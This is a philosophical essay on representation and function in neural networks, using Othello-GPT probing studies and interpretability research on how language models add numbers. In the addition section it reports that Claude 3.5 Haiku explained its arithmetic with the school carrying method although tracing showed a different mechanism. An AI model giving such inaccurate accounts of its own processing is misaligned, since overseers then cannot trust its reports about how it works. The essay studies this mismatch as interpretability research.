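Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations should carry *information* about the property, the network should *use* that information for its task, and the activations should be able to *misrepresent* the property. Harding does not regard these criteria as a complete theory of representation, but most such theories include something like them.

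**Information.** Activations carry information about a property if a probe can learn to predict it for new inputs. Othello-GPT's activations easily meet this criterion. But they also meet it for colour, because a non-linear probe can predict that too. The criterion applies to the whole range of a network's activations, since a single pattern carries information only relative to the other possible patterns and a way of decoding them.

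To test whether a network uses its information about a property, Harding would remove that information, leave all other information unchanged, and see whether the network does worse in the way we would expect. Since we don't know how later layers read the information, no probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers should be able to recover it after the edit.

Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues replaced the information instead of removing it, and the predictions changed to match the altered boards. It is hard to do this while leaving everything else unchanged. If it is Black's turn, for example, turning an opponent's disc into the mover's also turns a white disc into a black one. Harding allows that when we can't separate two properties in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

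We can test whether the direction represents a disc's owner or its colour by comparing turns. Adding the "mover's" direction makes the network treat the disc as black on Black's turn and as white on White's turn. The effect is the same on both turns if we describe it by owner, but it reverses if we describe it by colour. This seems a better reason to say the direction represents ownership than the fact that a linear probe can read it.

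Nanda and colleagues call the direction "my piece", which slightly overstates what it represents, because the network predicts both players' moves and plays on neither side. At most, the direction represents that the disc belongs to whoever moves next.

On Fred Dretske's account of information, a state carries the information that a disc is black only if the disc is black. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding allows for error by looking at how later layers use a state. The state misrepresents a disc if those layers treat the disc as belonging to the player about to move when it belongs to the opponent.

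The edits show that this can happen, because an edited network predicts moves that are legal on the false board and may be illegal on the real one. Errors that nobody had introduced would be more convincing. Harding's test is to correct the suspected error and see whether the output improves. In Othello, we would look for illegal predictions, check whether the probe reports a wrong disc on a relevant square, and edit that square to match the real board. The championship network would be a good subject, since it makes far more mistakes. If correcting the disc made the prediction legal, we could attribute the mistake to the network's misrepresenting the disc. If it didn't, the mistake might come from a local rule that doesn't use the network's representation of the board.

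### Discs, lamps and theories of content

Even if the direction meets all three criteria, it is unclear whether it stands for anything as specific as a disc. A panel of 64 lamps, each off, red or green, could change by the same rules as the squares in Othello. The lists of moves would be the same, so a network trained on them could end up with the same weights.

If a state's content depends on its causal role inside the network, the two networks have the same content. In both, the "mover's" direction depends on earlier moves in the same way and has the same effect on the predicted moves. This role gives us a reason to say that the direction represents "belongs to whoever moves next" instead of "black", but it doesn't determine whether the direction is about discs or lamps. Harding notes that defenders of such theories can add causal links to things outside the network. Ellie Pavlick does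 this. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think the network's task must itself involve the world.

Content might instead depend on training history. Nicholas Shea's theory, as Harding presents it, appeals to information that helps explain how a system performs a learned task. Ownership fits this well, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. History could also distinguish discs from lamps, but a program generated Othello-GPT's training games, so its history contained no discs, only the program's record of the squares. The championship network learned from games between people, so, awkwardly, its states might represent discs when Othello-GPT's did not, even if they played exactly the same role in both networks.

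A third possibility is that content depends on interpreters. The network's states would then stand for discs because researchers read its tokens as squares on an Othello board, and someone who used the network to predict the panel could equally well take them to stand for lamps. Most people think of pocket calculators this way. But interpreters can't decide whether a linear probe for colour succeeds.

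Harding avoids choosing between these theories by stipulating the network's task and considering only properties of its inputs. On this approach, the "mover's" direction represents a fact about the list of moves: under the rules, those moves leave a certain square with a certain player. This is enough for most explanations of the network's predictions.

Under all of these theories, the difference between discs and lamps doesn't affect which computation the network performs. As with the numbers and fruit in Shagrir's calculator, the content changes but the groupings stay the same, so even he should say that the computation is the same.

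### Content as a guide to discovery

The difference between colour and ownership is more important because it changes the groupings. Classifying by owner puts a black disc on Black's turn with a white disc on White's turn, whereas classifying by colour puts it with a black disc on White's turn. A defender of the semantic view could say that researchers found the right grouping only when they had the right idea about content.

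They certainly needed some such idea, because nobody can train a probe without labels, and theirs came from the Othello board. Li and colleagues also used the wrong labels, which misled them about the form of the representation. This is why Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions".

Methods that don't start from the board have had mixed results. In 2024, Robert Huben and others reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features of the board, though Cao and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders can recover board states. Cao and colleagues also measured how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and found that this distance tends to be shorter after an illegal move. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, their measure picks out the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time. It needs a collection of legal games for comparison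 but no labels for the squares.

Someone who had never heard of Othello might still have found the right grouping. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some parts of the network attend only to every other move. This pattern is visible in the attention weights and suggests that the network processes alternate moves differently. But someone who didn't know the rules would probably have needed much longer to work out what the network does with those moves.

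Even if content helps us find the computation, it doesn't follow that content helps to individuate it. The labels sort lists of moves into groups, and a program can do this from the moves alone, without any mention of discs. The same labels would train the same probe if we thought they were about lamps. Grouping by owner is justified because the "mover's" direction affects later layers, not because somebody thought of owners first.

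Shagrir could reply that there are countless ways to sort lists of moves, and that we need content to say which one matters. This reply is more plausible when the moves don't determine the labels. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on variants of Othello, some on one variant and some on a mixture. In a mixture, the same moves could presumably lead to different boards under different rules, so a program given only the moves could not work out the correct labels. But the network is also given only the moves. If they don't show which game is being played, its activations can't differ between the two boards, and no probe could tell the boards apart.

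## A language model adding two numbers

Othello-GPT learned from nothing but lists of moves. A large language model learns from text of every kind, and many such models can add, although nobody gave them a method for it. If someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59, it answers 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps in between and found two paths that run side by side:

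1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It goes from parts of the model that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 to a part that responds to sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. It goes from parts that respond to a final 6 and a final 9 to one that responds to this pair of digits, and from there to one that responds to sums ending in 5.

The only number ending in 5 that is less than five away from 92 is 95, so the two results together are enough.

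The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but when the researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers correct. Neither process makes the explanation match the mechanism, so a model's own account is poor evidence of what it computes.

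### How the tracing works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of units that processes each token's activations in place. A single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore worked with a substitute for these units, which they call a *replacement model*:

1. Train a second network to reproduce what the blocks of units put out, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.
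2. Run the original model on a prompt. Keep its attention as it is, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce its activations.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and discard the features that matter least.
4. Label the remaining features by hand and group those that play similar roles.
5. Change some of the features' contributions in the original model and see whether its later activations and its answer change as expected.

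The corrections guarantee that the two models give the same output for the prompt, but not that they compute it in the same way. Without corrections, the best replacement for a smaller model chose the same next token as that model on only half of a varied set of prompts. When the researchers changed a feature, the effects in the two models were similar one layer later but became less similar in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

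The evidence for the two paths is stronger than these figures suggest, because Ameisen and colleagues tested them in the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. When they reversed those for the final 9, it answered 91, although 6 and 6 would give 92. Neither answer rules out carrying, since 39 + 59 and 36 + 55 also carry a one. The estimate of about 92 hardly changed, which is stronger evidence against carrying. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the units column, so interfering with the units should have disturbed it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports features for the last digit and the tens digit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a replacement model.

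The labels given to features are less certain. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. The two labels differ because 7 + 8 fits only the second. The researchers found the mistake by plotting the feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For a feature that responds to harmful requests, for example, nobody can plot every possible input.

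They also explain why the model needs a step for particular pairs of digits. A unit's total, before it goes through the fixed function, is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. If we call the total *t*, then

*t*(1, 4) + *t*(2, 3) = *t*(1, 3) + *t*(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same amounts. A unit that responded to every sum of 5 would have a positive total for both pairs on the left. It would then have a positive total for at least one pair on the right, and those pairs add up to 4 and 6. So no such unit can respond to all sums of 5 and nothing else in a single step.

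### Circles and heuristics

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts from how models store numbers. Three models were given the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. In all three, the activations for a number lie close to a *helix*, here a straight line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, adding 6 and 9 on the circle that repeats every 10 gives 5, and adding 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 100 gives 95.

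In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix for a number, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model with a different first number, inserted activations calculated from the original number's helix, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations for the original number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect.

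They call the method the clock, after the algorithm for modular addition, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. Their results are good evidence that the model uses circles, but weaker evidence that it adds by rotating one number by the other.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single units in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these units to simple rules, such as responding when the first number is even or when the answer lies between 150 and 180. Each unit slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and together they usually raise the right answer's score the most. Switching off all the units for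 one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and generally had less effect on other problems.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A unit that responds when a sum ends in 5 implements a heuristic and also detects a position on the circle of 10. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for answers that begin with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles, so the helix is probably not the whole mechanism.

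The reliability of a collection of such rules matters more than whether we call it an "algorithm". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) counts addition circuits as "sound circuitry", the kind that would justify our trust if we found it inside a model. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics with a robust algorithm. Surprisingly, Llama3-8B had more relevant units on average for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but in total these units gave the correct answer slightly less support.

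*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces part of addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 units in one layer, and finds that the model also uses ordinary decimal addition for months and other cycles. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns that models can store numbers in similar ways and still differ in the functional structure they learn, so finding circles in a new model doesn't establish that it adds by the same method.

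### A missing carry

All these findings concern numbers short enough to be single tokens. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer digit by digit. They propose that the model estimates what the columns to the right contribute to each digit. If those columns add up to *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, starting with the nearest, the contribution is

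Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. On their account, the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, so a true value of 1.01 might be estimated as 0.98, and the carry would be lost. The activations do change gradually with Φ, and mistakes occur mostly in the regions between one digit and the next.

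Borderline carries also caused trouble for larger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro without code:

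- The model seems to shift one number sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, this could give 5679006, which is 5555550 + 123456.
- The model fails to carry when a column adds up to exactly 10, or carries when it adds up to 9.

GPT-5 mostly made mistakes of the first kind, and did better when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens group digits in threes. The carrying mistakes looked random. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* such columns is correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2 per cent risk per column and ten borderline columns, the sum is correct about 82 per cent of the time.

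If a model answers 80 when asked for 36 + 54, it may have failed at addition, or it may have correctly computed another function that agrees with addition on most inputs. Such a function always exists, because we can define it by listing the model's answers. GPT-J got 1,950 of the 10,000 short sums wrong, but it made no errors in computing the function defined by its own 10,000 answers.

The pattern of a model's mistakes can't settle whether it is failing to add or computing something else. Regular mistakes don't show that it is computing something else, because the adding circuit with the broken carry followed a perfectly regular rule, and we still called it broken. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the correct digit from activations that led to a wrong one, but this doesn't settle the question either. The activations also contain the column's sum and the carry, so a probe might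 combine these itself. Even if the model had worked out the correct digit and then output a different one, we would have to assume that it was supposed to output the sum to call its answer a mistake.

These findings help us say what the model computes. To call 80 a miscomputation in Piccinini's sense, we also need to know what the model has the function of computing.

### What the model should have answered

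A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If this training fixes its function, the model should give each continuation about the probability it has in such text. Nearly everyone who writes "36 + 54 =" goes on to write 90, so a model that treats 80 as likely is in error. But software usually picks the answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so 80 can appear even when the model gave it a suitably tiny probability. In that case, the model made no error. And if the text is about a pupil who always forgets to carry, the model should predict 80, and predicting 90 would be the error. On this view, the model's function is to predict text rather than to add, though the two usually require the same answer.

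Developers often train a model further by rewarding correct answers. The model's function might then be to give answers that earn the reward, in which case 80 is a mistake however common it is in text. But if the program that checks the answers has a bug and accepts 80, 80 is correct by this standard. The rewards also cover only a limited number of sums. If none of those sums had numbers longer than 20 digits, the rewards fit "add, but ignore the last carry in longer sums" just as well as addition. So the training may make 80 a mistake without making the same slip a mistake in a sum of 50-digit numbers.

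One solution is to consider what the model's parts are for. If training preserved some units because they helped the model carry digits in many short sums, carrying would still be their function in a longer sum. This resembles the historical account of function that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf applied to plankton, although training adjusts a single network instead of selecting among animals that reproduce.

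Nikankin and colleagues provide some of the history that such an account needs. They examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training and found that its final heuristics appeared gradually, while others appeared and later ceased to matter. At every stage they tested, switching off enough of the units relevant to a problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. This is good evidence that the units contributed to correct answers while training was shaping them.

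But the parts can extend the function to longer sums only if the model uses them for those sums. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a formula that predicted other models' accuracy at addition failed for Gemini Pro, and suggested that Gemini Pro may switch between algorithms as the numbers get longer. The formula worked for Gemini Pro once the prompt made it break the numbers into digits and write out every step.

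A model may also have no separate part for carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to represent the carry explicitly when it was trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The paper contrasts it with large models whose training data never required them to carry systematically. If a model has no separate part for carrying, the model as a whole can fail by answering 80 even though no part of it failed to carry.

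The developer's purpose avoids some of these problems. A company that sells an assistant wants it to answer sums correctly, including long ones, whether or not the checking program has a bug, so 80 is a mistake. But the developer may not want the network to do the adding. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini with code execution still made mistakes when it didn't run a program or miscopied the result. In a system like that, 80 could be a failure to use the calculator. We also can't learn much about the units inside from the developer's purpose because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

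If the user's purpose fixes the function, a shopper who needs the total price can call 80 a mistake. But Bie and colleagues asked for sums in order to study mistakes, so a wrong answer was useful to them, and they still rightly counted it as wrong. The function presumably depends on what people generally rely on the model for, which is again close to the developer's purpose. This also seems to follow from Piccinini's later account, which ties functions to the goals of organisms. Training would then explain how the model became able to serve those goals, but it would not be the source of the function.

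### Whether these functions are free of content

A mechanist can say that training fixes a function without appeal to content. Training would make the same adjustments if we renamed every token throughout the training data and the checking program, as with modular addition. We can state the resulting function as a rule about strings, as we did for the adding circuit.

The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku partly supports this. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in lists of academic references. One journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature helps the model predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature has the same function whether the numerals stand for years or for minutes in a table of astronomical measurements.

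A defender of the semantic view should argue that content explains why the training data had this pattern. People write 90 after 36 + 54 because the numerals stand for numbers and 90 stands for their sum. Programmers write checking programs that accept 90 for the same reason. What the numerals stand for also determines the right answer to sums that nobody has written down. If we're sure that a model is wrong about a new 50-digit sum, we seem to be relying on content, because training no longer determines the right answer.

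The mechanist can reply that people's reasons for writing 90 explain how the model came to have its function, but that we can describe the function without mentioning them. This seems right for 36 + 54. For the long sum, she can point out that the rule for adding column by column covers any number of digits without mentioning numbers. But she still has to explain why the model should follow this rule rather than another that fits the training. If the functions of the parts don't settle this, she must either appeal to someone's purposes or accept that the model's function doesn't make the long answer right or wrong.

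Purposes seem to bring content in more directly. An engineer working in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, types 36 + 54 and wants 112, because in octal these numerals stand for thirty, forty-four and seventy-four. A shopper who types the same thing wants 90. The inputs are identical, but the correct outputs differ because the numerals stand for different numbers. This is a stronger case than replacing numbers with fruit in a calculator, which left the correct output unchanged.

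The mechanist's best answer is to distinguish a model's function from what a particular user wants from it. If the model receives only "36 + 54" from both users, its input is the same, so it can't have the function of answering 112 to one and 90 to the other. If the engineer adds that she is using octal, the inputs differ, and one rule about strings can cover both.

That leaves the developer's purpose. The engineer who built the adding circuit could have copied its table of strings without knowing what they meant, but no developer could write such a table for a general assistant. The developer wants the assistant to answer questions correctly, and which answer is correct depends on what the question means. If the model should output 90 only because 90 is the correct answer to a question, content helps determine which function it should compute. The mechanist can still say that this content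 belongs to the question and the answer. It doesn't follow that we need to know what the activations stand for to say how the model gets from one to the other.
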